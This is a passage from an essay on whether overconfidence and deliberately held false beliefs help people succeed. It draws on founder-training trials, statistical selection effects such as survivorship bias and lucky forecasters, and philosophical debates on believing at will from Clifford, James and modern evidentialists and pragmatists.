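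The most relevant trials concern founders. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combines four experiments in Milan, Turin and London, with 759 firms. Every founder took a business course that taught the same tools, such as customer surveys. A randomly chosen group also learned to use the tools as a scientist would, by writing down a theory of why the business should work, deriving predictions from it and testing them.

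One founder in this group sold consumer electronics and believed that customers cared about solving a problem, not technical details. To test this, he advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular devices. They sold much better than the cards he advertised the usual way, and memory cards came to make up a third of his business.

The training made founders 9.8 percentage points more likely to give up on their project. It also made them more likely to change their customers or their basic offer once or twice, rather than never or many times. On average, their revenue grew faster than the other founders' did. Camuffo and colleagues think the training made founders search more efficiently and doubt their ideas more.

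These results go against the advice to cultivate near-delusional self-belief, at least for a typical founder, but they don't settle whether it helps the few who become extremely successful. The researchers followed firms for at most 16 months. Many of the firms had no revenue, and the average was under €16,000. A founder who gives up after a disappointing test usually saves time and money, but a few of the abandoned projects might have become enormous. Finding out would require following many more firms for many more years.

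### The valley of bad rationality

Becoming more accurate can make a person's decisions worse. In *Incremental Progress and the Valley* (2009), Yudkowsky points out that the theorems in favour of rationality apply to perfect reasoners, and that there is no theorem that a flawed reasoner will do better after each step towards perfection. Rationalists use the term "valley of bad rationality" for the period when a learner does worse than before.

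People can enter the valley by correcting an error that was offsetting another. Suppose a woman is often offered investments in projects that gain her 100 if they succeed and lose her 100 if they fail. She should accept any project with a better than even chance of success. But she overestimates every project's chance by 25 percentage points, and she fears loss so much that she treats losing 100 like losing 300.

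Her fear alone would make her demand a 75% chance of success, because 0.75 × 100 = 0.25 × 300. But she adds 25 points to every estimate, so she accepts projects whose true chance is above 50%, as she should. Then she takes a course that fixes her overconfidence but not her fear. A project with a 60% chance of success is worth 20 on average. Before the course, she would have estimated its chance at 85% and accepted it. Now she correctly estimates it at 60%, and her fear of the loss makes her turn it down.

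The table shows how she does if true chances are spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

| Errors she still has | Accepts if the true chance is above | Average gain per project offered |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence and fear | 50% | 25 |
| Fear only | 75% | 18.75 |
| Overconfidence only | 25% | 18.75 |
| Neither | 50% | 25 |

She loses a quarter of her gains if she corrects only one error, whichever of the two it is. Correcting both only returns her to where she started, so it would look like a waste of effort if these were the only projects she ever faced.

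However, the two errors cancel out only for some projects. Suppose instead that she could gain 100 or lose 300. She should demand a chance of success above 75%. Her fear makes her demand 90%, but her overconfidence lowers this to 65%, so she will accept some projects that lose money on average. Someone without either error would do well with both kinds of project.

The trials of training mostly could not detect this problem. In the racing exercise, trained students were less confident in their decisions and more likely to withdraw, which happened to be the right choice. An exercise in which racing was right would have shown whether the training made students better at judging evidence or just more cautious. The founders' extra doubt, at least, does not seem to have lowered their revenue on average.

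Yudkowsky mainly replies that people who argue for keeping an illusion usually consider one step and ignore the later ones. The woman could go on to work on her fear. He finds it hard to believe that the strongest possible entrepreneur would still need overconfidence. But he admits that he knows little about how to stay motivated or be happy without illusions, and that no particular person is guaranteed to get out of the valley.

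The idea can also become an excuse, because it lets people credit rationality when a student of it does well and say she is still in the valley when she does badly. To avoid this, someone would have to say in advance which two errors are offsetting each other and what should happen when she corrects the second. *Pitfalls of Rationality*, a LessWrong page that collects essays on the subject, separates the harm people do themselves by trying to be rational from the community's lack of visible success. That lack of success could easily have other causes.

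### Other reasons for modest gains

In his 2009 essay, Alexander thought that willpower was the biggest obstacle. He used himself as an example, because he had concluded that he should be studying but wrote the essay instead. If willpower is what people lack, even perfect training in judgment would change little.

Knowledge of a particular field may also matter more than general skill at reasoning. A person who has studied probability and game theory but has just learned the rules of chess will lose to someone who has played for years. Alexander compared reasoning techniques to calculus, which describes how pool balls move but won't make anyone a good player.

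*When is rationality useful?* (2019) suggests that rationality helps people avoid mistakes more than it helps them do good work. On this view, it should matter most where feedback is rare, as in philosophy, or where a single mistake could be disastrous. It should matter less for entrepreneurs, who learn more by trying things than by working them out beforehand. The trials with founders fit this only partly. The founders did benefit from better reasoning, but they had largely learned how to run informative experiments.

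Success usually depends on several things going right, and some of them are luck. One commenter in the 2025 exchange said an employee could get rich by learning a valuable skill, negotiating a good salary, saving much of it and investing the savings sensibly. If she has a 50% chance of managing each step, and the steps are independent, her chance of managing all four is about 6%. Training that raised her chance at one step to 90% would nearly double her overall chance, to about 11%, but about 89% of people like her would still fail, and many would conclude that the training didn't work.

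Finally, the people who join the community are not a random sample. Some members think it attracts the "walking wounded", who come because their lives are going badly. A person who rises from far below average to slightly above it has gained a lot but won't impress outsiders. Others join because they are already clever and ambitious, which makes the community look more effective than it is. Members who do well may also get busy and stop posting, so newcomers meet fewer of them.

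## Could successful people look irrational through selection alone?

The most successful people could be less accurate than the moderately successful even if false beliefs only did harm. Suppose each of the 2,000 people in a town can take either a sure 10 or a gamble that has a 1% chance of paying 500 and otherwise pays nothing. The gamble is worth 5 on average. A thousand people know this and take the sure 10. The other thousand overconfidently put their chance of winning at 5%, which makes the gamble seem worth 25, so they take it and about ten of them win.

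| Final result | Number of people | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 990 | All overconfident |
| 10 | 1,000 | All accurate |
| 500 | About 10 | All overconfident |

Accuracy rises and then falls with success, as the bell-curve claim predicts. Yet the accurate people average 10 and the overconfident people average 5.

Overconfidence raises a person's chance of ending up with 500 from zero to 1% because it gets her to gamble, but it doesn't improve her odds of winning the gamble.

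The hump appears because the gamble is a bad bet. If it paid 2,000, it would be worth 20 on average, and accurate people who cared only about the average payoff would take it too. Half the winners would then be accurate. In practice, many accurate people would still refuse because they couldn't afford to end up with nothing, so overconfident people can be over-represented at the top even when the bet is good.

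The same effect can occur without an all-or-nothing gamble. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March in which many firms compete to come first. The more competitors there are, the more likely the winner is to be the firm with the most variable results, even if its average is poor.

### Forecasters who called the big surprise

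In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found something similar among professional forecasters, using quarterly predictions of interest rates and inflation from a *Wall Street Journal* survey. The analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of unusual outcomes, six, had the worst overall record. This analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others, according to Denrell's *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013). Another analyst, Sung Won Sohn, was one of the few to foresee a rise in inflation, partly because a Californian manufacturer couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

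In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang explains that people who use all the available information rarely predict extreme events, because such events are rare, while people who overreact to a single clue predict them more often. Suppose inflation varies around its usual rate with a standard deviation of one point, and each analyst gets a clue whose error has the same standard deviation. If the clue suggests a rise of two points, a sensible analyst halves it and predicts one, while an analyst who overreacts predicts the full two.

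When inflation comes in two points above normal, there is a 50% chance that the analyst who overreacts predicted a rise at least that large, compared with a 2% chance for the sensible analyst. But the overreacting analyst predicts such rises about 8% of the time, although they happen only about 2% of the time, and more than four-fifths of these predictions are wrong. Her average squared error is twice the sensible analyst's.

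People who check forecasts only after a surprise will therefore tend to admire the worse forecaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows this with 10,000 simulated outcomes. One forecaster makes the best possible prediction each time, and the other adds 2.5 to it. Across all outcomes, the good forecaster is off by 0.64 on average and the biased one by 2.51. But across the highest 5% of outcomes, the good forecaster is off by 1.35 on average and the biased one by 1.16.

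A post on the finance blog Daily Speculations criticises Denrell and Fang's study for using only three years of data, from 2002 to 2005. It also objects to their measure, which was roughly how often a forecaster's prediction was more than 20% away from the average forecast when the outcome was too. The measure had a correlation of 0.53 with forecasting error, but the blogger argues that some such link was bound to appear, since forecasters who stray far from the average will usually be wrong. That is a fair point about how surprising the result is, but it doesn't weaken the warning to people who choose advisers by their famous successes, because the warning depends on this link.

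It is less certain that the bold forecasters believed what they said. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that forecasters who expect to be evaluated only after extreme events have a reason to exaggerate how likely those events are. Denrell says that he and Fang chose the survey because its forecasters had no incentive to be optimistic, but an analyst might still hope that a bold call would make her famous. In a *New Yorker* article excerpted by NYU Stern, Fang says that bold forecasters "tend to overestimate how likely extreme events are". If they did, they were overconfident and not just seeking attention, but published forecasts alone can't show what they believed.

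### Why the second tier can be more skilled

Early luck can also push less skilled people to the top, even if nobody takes larger risks. Denrell and Chengwei Liu (2012) simulated five million players in a game of 50 rounds. Players differed in skill and in how much each result affected the next one. According to the health news site The Doctor Will See You Now, skill was highest among players with about 40 successes and lower among those with more, including those who succeeded in all 50 rounds.

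A simpler version shows why. Suppose half of the players are strong and win 80% of rounds, and the other half are weak and win 60%. In half of the games, each round is independent. In the rest, the result of the first round repeats 49 times, as when an early contract locks in a company's customers for good.

| Rounds won out of 50 | Share of these players who are strong |
|---|---|
| 30 | Under 1% |
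| 35 | 42% |
| 40 | 99% |
| 45 | Over 99% |
| 50 | 57% |

A weak player is very unlikely to win 40 or 45 rounds, because that takes many separate successes. Even a strong player wins all 50 independent rounds only about once in 70,000 games. Almost everyone with a perfect score therefore played a game in which the first result repeated, so they had to win only once.

If accuracy helps people win, this process could produce a hump in accuracy. But strong players average 40 wins and weak ones 30 in both kinds of game, so it is always better to be strong. The players with perfect scores are still slightly stronger than average, unlike the big winners in the gambling town, who are all overconfident. Luck of this kind can explain why the people at the top are less accurate than those just below them, but not why they would be less accurate than the general public.

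Music charts show a similar pattern. Liu and Tsay describe an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American charts between 1980 and 2008. On average, acts that had reached the top 20 got no higher than about 40th to 45th with their next single. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted position for their next single. That position is only a rough guide to talent, since it also depends on fashion and marketing.

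The drop doesn't always come at the very top. Liu and Tsay surveyed academics about which papers had the most impact and found signs of a dip among fairly highly cited papers, particularly in management. They also built a model in which luck produces a dip in the middle. They cite Swedish earnings data as an example of ability falling at the top, but the Finnish and Norwegian records don't show the same fall.

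### Survivors, failures and success stories

If a magazine in the gambling town profiled the ten big winners and ignored the 990 losers, overconfidence would look like a good strategy. Its readers would compare overconfident people who had 500 each with the accurate people they knew, who had 10. Judging a strategy only by the people for whom it worked is called survivorship bias. Real magazines can create the same bias because they rarely profile founders who believed in themselves and failed.

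Including every company still in business wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because lasting a long time can be weak evidence of skill. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulated an industry of 50 firms. Each firm's performance was its skill, either 0 or 1, plus luck. In every period the worst-performing tenth of firms closed and new ones replaced them. When each firm's luck was fixed for life and drawn from a long-tailed distribution, in which very large values are fairly common, the share of skilled firms rose at first and then fell back towards half. Firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

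Surviving that long takes an extremely high score, and skill adds only one point to a firm's score. If luck follows a normal distribution, a skilled firm is about 43 times as likely as an unskilled one to score above 4. With the long-tailed luck in the simulation, it is only 1.3 times as likely to score above 4 and 1.02 times as likely to score above 50.

The share of skilled firms kept rising when luck changed every period, because each period was a new test. By this reasoning, building several companies in unrelated industries is much better evidence of good judgment than owning shares in one company that has grown for 30 years.

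People find it hard to allow for missing failures, even when they know that failures are missing. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, asked participants to bet on which of two unnamed founders, a college graduate or a dropout, was more likely to build a billion-dollar company. Some participants first saw five successful founders who had graduated, some saw five who had dropped out, and the rest saw no examples. Both lists used the same companies, each of which had at least one founder of each kind. Spotify, for example, had Martin Lorentzon, who graduated, and Daniel Ek, who didn't.

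The main analysis covered 1,317 people. Those who saw examples had all confirmed that they knew the examples were one-sided.

| Examples they saw | Bet on the graduate | At least "fairly confident" in their bet |
|---|---|---|
| Five graduates | 87% | 85% |
| None | 47% | 74% |
| Five dropouts | 32% | 78% |

The choice of examples moved the bets by 55 percentage points. Many participants also made up reasons for their bets, such as graduates being persistent or dropouts being creative.

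Participants' confidence also differed widely between the groups, which matters because a slight push can make someone who is almost undecided switch their bet. On a scale from −100 (certain of the dropout) to 100 (certain of the graduate), the average was 45 for people who saw graduates and −21 for people who saw dropouts. But participants had little reason to think hard about the question. They could win $1, and the researchers put either founder's chance of success at 1 in 500, so a bet was worth a fifth of a cent on average.

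The experiment was about education, not overconfidence, but stories about founders who ignored the odds could easily mislead readers in the same way. Writers also choose which successes to describe. Lifchits and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary case in which four of the five chosen successes share a feature that only six of all 17 successes have. In their example, the feature is more closely associated with failure.

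Studying only successes can sometimes support correct conclusions. Lifchits and colleagues show that if a feature is more common in a representative sample of successes than in the whole population, people with the feature are more likely to succeed. In the gambling town, all the big winners are overconfident but only half the population is, so someone could correctly infer that overconfident people are more likely to win 500. They would be wrong only if they also inferred that overconfident people do better on average, or that the false belief improves the odds.

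### Why the richest person is rarely the most accurate

If two traits are imperfectly correlated, the person who ranks highest on one will usually not rank highest on the other. The tallest basketball player is rarely the best. Suppose accuracy and success are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3. The most successful person in a million is about 4.75 standard deviations above average in success, so the best guess is that she is 0.3 × 4.75, or about 1.4, standard deviations above average in accuracy. If so, more than 76,000 people in the million are more accurate than she is.

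An observer who met her after meeting some of those 76,000 might wrongly conclude that extreme success goes with poor judgment. In this case, average accuracy keeps rising with success. Someone one standard deviation above average in success is expected to be only 0.3 standard deviations above average in accuracy, but the most successful person is still expected to be more accurate than the moderately successful. Imperfect correlation explains why the most successful people aren't generally the most accurate, but average accuracy would fall at the top only if something else were involved, such as risky gambles or lasting luck.

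How talented the winners are depends on how the competition works. *Talent vs Luck* (2018) simulated random events that raised or lowered people's wealth. The richest person in 100 runs had only average talent. The most talented people did better on average than the moderately talented, but the moderately talented were so numerous that one of them was more likely to be extremely lucky. *Inequalities, chance and success in sport competitions* (2019) simulated knockout contests, in which the winner needed both luck and very high talent, although some of the unlucky losers were more talented.

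Repeated selection can also leave the people at the top too similar for their differences to matter much. Liu and Tsay discuss an earlier study by March, in which school superintendents in Wisconsin all seemed to have the same chances of promotion or dismissal. March's explanation was that people who have passed many rounds of selection are all highly skilled, so chance decides who goes further. This effect alone would make average accuracy level off near the top, not fall.

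### When success comes before the false beliefs

A successful person may have been accurate before succeeding and become less accurate afterwards. Kahneman suspected that past successes and other people's admiration make influential people overconfident. Power can also discourage others from correcting them. Suppose a founder asks ten colleagues about a plan that four of them support and six privately think will fail. If three of the six keep quiet because she could fire them, she hears four opinions in favour and three against. She may then reach the wrong conclusion even if she weighs those opinions perfectly well.

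Some experiments support this. Nathanael Fast and colleagues found in *Power and Overconfident Decision-Making* (2012) that people who felt powerful were more overconfident and lost money as a result. In some of the experiments, participants only had to recall a time when they had power over someone, which is very different from running a large company for ten years. Still, the experiments suggest that feeling powerful can produce overconfidence even without flattering employees.

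Companies can have the same problem. A Warwick Business School article on Liu's work says that successful firms tend to be overconfident and have little incentive to change how they recruit. Employers rarely find out how rejected candidates turned out, so they don't notice the good ones they missed. They also train the people they hire, who then perform well enough to make the choice look right.

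Observers may add to the problem by giving winners too much credit. In research by Liu that the same article describes, 58% of people still assumed that the most successful performers were the most skilled when they were not, despite clear feedback and a reward for accuracy. A founder surrounded by people who make this mistake has little reason to question her own judgment. She can also survive more mistakes than she once could. A $1 million loss that could ruin a small business owner might barely affect a billionaire.

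### How to tell selection from a real benefit

To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need to record people's beliefs before the outcome, follow the failures as well as the successes, and compare people who took similar risks. The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Accuracy of future top performers, before they succeed | Among people who take the same gamble |
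|---|---|---|
| False beliefs improve the odds | Lower than that of the moderately successful | The overconfident win more often |
| Overconfident people gamble more | Lower than that of the moderately successful | Both groups win equally often |
| Early luck decides who reaches the top | Lower than that of the next tier | The accurate win slightly more often |
| Success makes people inaccurate | No lower than that of the moderately successful | Both groups win equally often |

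Several of these explanations could be true at once. Comparing people who take the same gamble may not isolate the effect of overconfidence, because overconfident founders may also have different ideas, skills or families from accurate ones. An ideal experiment would take people who had already decided to start a company, raise the confidence of a random half, and compare how the two halves did.

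Even then, extreme success is so rare that the study would have to be huge. If 1% of ordinary founders succeeded and the false belief doubled that to 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 founders in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To study founders of giant companies, they would need far more people than they could recruit.

Average returns are easier to measure, and they matter more to most people deciding whether to copy the winners. The British household survey recorded people's optimism before they became self-employed and included those who went on to do badly. Among the self-employed, the more optimistic earned less on average, as in the gambling town.

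Selection by success can't explain all overconfidence. New business owners put their chances of success at 8.1 out of 10 when most of them had yet to achieve much. Selection also can't easily explain the results of randomised experiments that count everyone, whether or not they succeed. In Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiments, the prospect of an interview made people more confident, and people who became more confident because of misleading feedback were more convincing, though these benefits were small.

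Selection also can't easily explain why revenue grew faster for the founders who learned to test their ideas like scientists, because researchers assigned that training at random. Selection can still bias a randomised trial if people drop out. For example, if founders whose companies failed had stopped answering the researchers, training that encouraged reckless gambles could have looked better than it was.

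## Can you hold a belief because it is useful, and should you?

Some false beliefs seem to help the people who hold them, if only slightly. Suppose a founder thinks her company has a 20% chance of succeeding, but becomes convinced that she would work better if she believed it was 80%. She now has a reason to want to be more optimistic. Philosophers have argued for well over a century about whether a reason like that can change someone's mind, and whether it should.

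### Why you can't just decide to believe

You can't decide to believe that today is Christmas the way you can decide to raise your right hand. Nobody can blush at will either, but that is an accident of human biology, and it is easy to imagine people who could. In *Deciding to Believe*, an essay from the 1970s, the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that believing at will is impossible for reasons that go beyond human biology.

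Williams's argument against believing at will, which Hieronymi (2004) quotes in *Controlling Attitudes*, starts from the idea that to believe something is to take it to be true. If the founder could choose to believe something, she could do so whether or not it was true. But if she remembered choosing the belief, she would know that she had not based it on her company's prospects, and she could no longer regard it as her view of them. So she could never know that she had acquired a particular belief at will. Williams doubted that people could know they had an ability if they had to deny every time they had used it successfully.

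Jonathan Bennett, another philosopher, replied with an imaginary community called Credam. Its members occasionally will themselves to believe something and then forget that they did so. They know this happens, but they never know which of their beliefs they formed this way. Hieronymi thinks the example defeats Williams's argument as he stated it, but she still agrees with his conclusion.

Her own explanation distinguishes reasons that bear on whether something is true from reasons that bear on whether it would be good to believe it. The same fact can be a reason of both kinds. Suppose today is Friday and a student has an exam on Wednesday. That is a reason to think she will do well, because she has time to study. It may also be a reason to want to think so, because worrying would spoil her weekend. If the first reason convinces her, she already believes she will do well, but if only the second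 does, she believes that it would be nice to believe it and is as worried as before. The founder is in the same position, because "I would work better" is a reason of the second kind.

*Believing at Will Is Possible* (2015), a paper in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, makes an exception for beliefs whose truth depends on someone holding them. Suppose a perfect mind-reader will give you $10 if you believe you will get $10. You know the belief will be true once you have it, so you can adopt it. The exception doesn't cover most overconfidence. The violinist's inflated belief improved her real chance of winning, but she still overestimated that chance.

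### Getting there indirectly

People can still influence what they believe by changing what they see, whom they meet and what they do. The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that faith in God was a good bet, because it might win eternal happiness and risked very little. He advised people who couldn't believe to behave like believers. In *The Will to Believe*, the psychologist and philosopher William James loosely translated this advice as "take holy water, and have masses said; belief will come". James doubted that this would work on anyone who didn't already find Catholicism somewhat plausible.

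A founder could similarly spend her evenings with other optimistic founders, read only about companies that survived, stop opening the report on cancelled subscriptions, and give her pitch every day. The experienced debaters came to believe their own side's facts after 15 minutes of preparation, which suggests that some of this would work.

*Don't Believe Wrong Things*, an essay on the blog Putanumonit, describes how someone might come to hold a false belief. They hear a claim often enough for it to feel familiar, associate it with something pleasant, and accept other claims that fit with it. Eventually they forget where they first heard it. A colleague of the author decided to believe in one conspiracy theory and chose the faked moon landing. The author guesses that the colleague once put the odds against it at a million to one and would now put them at a hundred to one. If so, he has made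 the idea seem about ten thousand times more likely, but he still doesn't believe it. Two other men watched many hours of flat-Earth videos hoping to be converted, but were not.

It can also be hard to tell whether the method has worked. Yudkowsky once met a woman who said she had behaved as if God existed until she came to believe it. He noticed that she always talked about how her belief helped her and never about how God did. He concluded that she only thought she believed in God. A founder in the same position would tell people she was certain to succeed but still make sure she could return to her old job.

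### The doublethink argument

Yudkowsky's main objection, in *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)*, is that nobody can choose their own biases well. Someone who wanted to decide when to be rational, and to pick the biases that made her happiest, would first need an accurate view of what each bias would do to her. She would then have to forget that view, and forget having forgotten it. If she instead stays biased without learning the effects, she is taking a blind risk, which he calls "willful stupidity".

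His example is a driver who overrates her skill and so doesn't bother with a seat belt. Suppose being carefree is worth 50 units a year to her, and she would lose 100,000 in a serious accident. If her carelessness adds 1 in 10,000 to her yearly chance of such an accident, she loses 10 units a year on average and comes out ahead. If it adds 1 in 1,000, she loses 100 and comes out behind. To tell which is true, she has to estimate how well she really drives, and then she no longer overrates herself.

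*Don't Believe Wrong Things* adds that the choice is hard to reverse. A person who comes to believe in a religion for its benefits will not consider switching to another with ten times the benefits, because she will think that one is false. The essay compares this to offering Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less opposed to murder. After one pill, he would mind the next a little less, and he could end up taking every pill he was offered. He could safely take a few only if he had a way to make himself stop.

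The doublethink argument seems too strong in one respect, because the driver needn't work out her own chances if someone else has studied people like her. If a large trial showed that founders did better after a course that made them overrate their chances by ten points, a founder could sign up without estimating her own. No such trial exists, and the experiments that raised people's confidence mostly produced small benefits or none. The course would also have to work on people who knew its purpose.

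Another reply is that people can end up with useful false beliefs without choosing them. A commenter on *In Defence of False Beliefs* pointed out that natural selection could have given people biases that tended to benefit them, at least in the conditions their ancestors lived in. Traditions could spread the same way, if groups with a certain false belief did better than groups without it. And some people may just be lucky in their errors, like the investor whose overconfidence cancelled out her fear of loss.

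This reply shows that useful false beliefs could exist without anyone having known the truth first, but it is less helpful to someone deciding what to believe now. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which may not make anyone rich or happy. Traditions can spread because they benefit the group or its leaders. Lucky people can't tell from their own experience that they are lucky. At most, the reply gives someone a reason not to rush to correct an error that has done no visible harm.

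Another person could also choose the useful belief for you. A running coach who knows that an athlete is two seconds slower than her rival might motivate her by saying the gap is half a second. This works only if the coach is well informed and on her side. But many founders' closest advisers are investors with shares in dozens of companies. Those investors may gain if every founder they back takes a long shot, even though most of those founders lose.

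A simpler plan from the same discussion was to find out which beliefs cause success and adopt them. One commenter objected that many successful people believe absurd things, and nobody can tell whether they succeeded because of those beliefs or in spite of them. Someone else asked whether the same doubt applies to true beliefs, and to some extent it does. But a founder who thinks half of her trial customers will pay can check this within a month, whereas she may never find out whether exaggerated faith in herself helped.

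### Two people who tried it

Soares, an AI safety researcher, thought people could avoid the problem by holding both beliefs at once. In *Dark Arts of Rationality*, he described keeping useful falsehoods in mental compartments. He knew his willpower ran out, but while studying he told himself that it didn't, which stopped him from using tiredness as an excuse. He found that "My willpower does not deplete" worked better than the more accurate "My willpower is not depleted yet". He also thought it moderately likely that he could understand any idea a human had ever had, and treated this as certain when an idea felt too hard for him.

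He went further with his work. He convinced his intuitions that dangerous AI would arrive within about 15 years. His considered estimate was much less definite, but the deadline made him work harder. He warned readers that this could cause guilt and intense stress. A note at the top of the essay now disclaims it and says people can get all the same benefits without believing anything false.

*A Dialogue on Doublethink*, a LessWrong post by Brienne, describes a similar change of mind. She had been late for almost everything until she learned to look at a deadline, move it earlier in her mind and forget the original. She would be surprised at the airport to find that the flight she thought left at 2:00 actually left at 2:30. For three years she arrived 5 to 15 minutes early, and she sent herself reminders of the real time so that she wouldn't walk out of meetings that hadn't begun.

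She gave it up because of what it did to the rest of her thinking. Her boyfriend had told her for months that she seemed resentful when he asked her for things, and she had sincerely denied it. Soon after she stopped deceiving herself on purpose, she noticed that he was right. She also began to catch several moments a day when something didn't make sense, up from a couple a week. She thinks these moments last a fraction of a second, so someone who sometimes has good reason to ignore them will miss one while deciding whether to ignore it. The Victorian mathematician Clifford, discussed below, had much the same worry about the habit of believing without evidence.

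Both accounts are self-reports, and Brienne was looking for an improvement when she found one. A commenter who seems to be Soares replied that many rationalists he knew lacked motivation rather than accuracy, and that some who reasoned better than he did got less done. *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality*, also on LessWrong, argues the opposite, that breaking down mental compartments helps people achieve their goals. Brienne admits she is sometimes late now. She could probably have kept most of the benefit without believing anything false by writing "leave at 11:30" in her diary as a plan.

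### Clifford's shipowner and James's climber

Even if the founder could make herself overconfident, it might be wrong to. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), William Clifford imagined a shipowner who suspects that his old ship needs expensive repairs. He reminds himself how many storms it has survived, trusts in Providence and becomes sincerely convinced that it is safe. It sinks, killing the emigrants on board, and he collects the insurance. Clifford held the shipowner responsible for their deaths because his evidence gave him no right to his belief. In Clifford's view, he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

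One could object that the shipowner's fault was failing to inspect the ship, and that he could have been as optimistic as he liked if he had inspected it. Clifford replied that a person who is already convinced, or wants to be, can't investigate fairly. He also thought that every belief held without good evidence makes the believer more credulous and encourages other people to deceive him. He concluded that believing on insufficient evidence is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone".

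The shipowner resembles a founder whose employees have put their savings into her company. It is less clear that Clifford's rule should cover a belief that affects almost nobody else, such as a pensioner's opinion of her own singing. Clifford insisted that no belief is that private, but gave little evidence.

James thought that Clifford was too afraid of being fooled. People want to believe truths and avoid errors, but these aims conflict because the surest way to avoid error is to believe nothing. James compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever so that nobody gets hurt. He argued that people may let their hopes decide a question if the evidence can't settle it, both answers seem possible to them, the choice is important, and they can't avoid it. Scientific questions rarely meet these conditions, since scientists can usually wait for more data.

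He also thought some things become true only because people believe in them beforehand. You are more likely to make a friend if you assume the other person likes you. A few robbers can rob a whole train because each passenger expects to fight alone. James thought people win promotions partly by counting on them, though he didn't consider that they might be confident because they are good at their jobs.

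His best-known example is a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a dangerous leap. Confidence will steady his feet, so suppose he has a 90% chance of making it if he believes his chance is 90%, and a 30% chance if he believes it is 30%. Either belief would be accurate if he held it. He can't choose between them by judging the width of the gap and the strength of his legs, because his chance also depends on which one he chooses. He would be foolish to choose the pessimistic one.

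The example therefore supports confident beliefs that make themselves true, but it doesn't show that a false belief is ever justified. It also depends on the climber having no other way out. If a rescue party is coming and waiting is 99% safe, he should wait, but confidence might make him jump.

Founders rarely meet James's conditions. They usually have some evidence, such as how often similar companies fail, and experts had advised the Canadian inventors with the lowest grade to stop. Founders can also often test an idea before committing to it. Clifford himself allowed people to act on a probability without believing, because acting is often how they get better evidence. A founder who thinks her chance of success is 20% can do this by launching a trial product.

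### Can usefulness make a belief rational?

Modern philosophers debate what counts as a reason to believe something. Evidentialists accept only evidence, while pragmatists also count the benefits of having the belief.

Thomas Kelly defended an evidentialist position in *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003). He criticised the view that people should follow evidence only because true beliefs would serve their goals. Evidence seems to give people reasons for belief regardless of their goals. Suppose you don't care whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, and then come across strong proof that he was. You have a reason to believe it, even though the truth serves none of your goals. Or suppose you are looking forward to a film and overhear how it ends. You didn't want to know, but it would be irrational to doubt what you heard just because you would enjoy the film more.

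The filmgoer's reason to believe what she heard is that someone who had seen the film said so. A critic could reply that everyone has an interest in reliable habits of thought, and that ignoring evidence about a film would weaken those habits. But that interest doesn't seem to be why she should believe what she heard.

In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), Stephen Stich took the pragmatist view that good reasoning is whatever reasoning gets people the things they value. He argued that few people would value true beliefs for their own sake if they thought about it, and that true beliefs aren't always the most useful. He gives the example of a man who knows when his flight leaves, catches it and dies when it crashes. If he had been wrong about the time and missed the flight, he would have lived. But he had no way of knowing that in advance, and people who know when their flights leave do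 better on average, so the example doesn't help anyone choose a false belief.

Susanna Rinard argues in *No Exception for Belief* (2017) that philosophers should judge beliefs as they judge everything else. When someone decides whether to go for a walk or repaint the kitchen, all the advantages and disadvantages count, and Rinard sees no good reason to treat believing differently. Her view also gives a single answer about what to believe. On other views, a belief may be irrational by one standard and sensible by another, which leaves the person to choose between the standards.

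In *Believing for Practical Reasons* (2019), Rinard responds to the objection that people can't believe things for practical reasons. She grants for the sake of argument that nobody can believe without evidence, but replies that evidence might make a belief possible without being the person's reason for holding it. Similarly, you need a key to get into your house, but the key isn't why you go in. A founder who looks for encouraging evidence because she wants to be confident might fit this description.

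Evidentialists and pragmatists disagree less about what to do than it seems. If a madman will kill your family unless you take a pill that makes you think the Earth is flat, an evidentialist can agree that you should take it. She will say that taking the pill is rational but the resulting belief isn't, while Rinard can say that both are. This disagreement affects only the wording of the bell-curve claim. If the most successful people have less accurate beliefs that benefit them, pragmatists could accept that pattern but deny that it shows a fall in rationality.

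### False beliefs that lead to knowledge

Some philosophers defend certain irrational beliefs because of what people learn or achieve with them. In *The Epistemic Innocence of Irrational Beliefs* (2020), Lisa Bortolotti calls such a belief "epistemically innocent" if it brings a significant gain in knowledge or understanding that the person couldn't easily have got otherwise. She has discussed, for example, a musician who was severely paralysed in a car crash and wrongly believed that his former partner was still with him. Without the delusion, he might have despaired and stopped talking to people and taking in what they told him.

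Overconfidence could sometimes qualify as innocent. A founder who overrates her chances may enter an industry she would otherwise have avoided, and learn things about it that nobody knew. But if a small trial would have taught her the same things, her error wasn't necessary and doesn't meet Bortolotti's condition. Bortolotti also doesn't recommend acquiring such beliefs, and an innocent belief can still be irrational.

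In *Grit* (2019), Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul point out that people often give up on long projects because they lose confidence, not because they lack willpower, and that setbacks are evidence that a project will fail. Suppose a novelist is 60% sure that her book is good enough to publish. If it is, each publisher still has a 90% chance of rejecting it. If it isn't, they will all reject it. If she updates strictly on the evidence, her confidence falls to 34% after ten rejections and 15% after twenty.

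Real evidence is rarely this clear, and Morton and Paul argue that reasonable people can differ in how much they need before changing their minds. A gritty novelist might stay fairly confident through ten rejections and reconsider only after twenty. They think this can be rational, especially for people who would otherwise get discouraged too soon. It is less likely to be rational for someone so poor that another failed year would ruin her. Their argument allows slow updating, but it doesn't support a founder who would stay certain after any number of failures.

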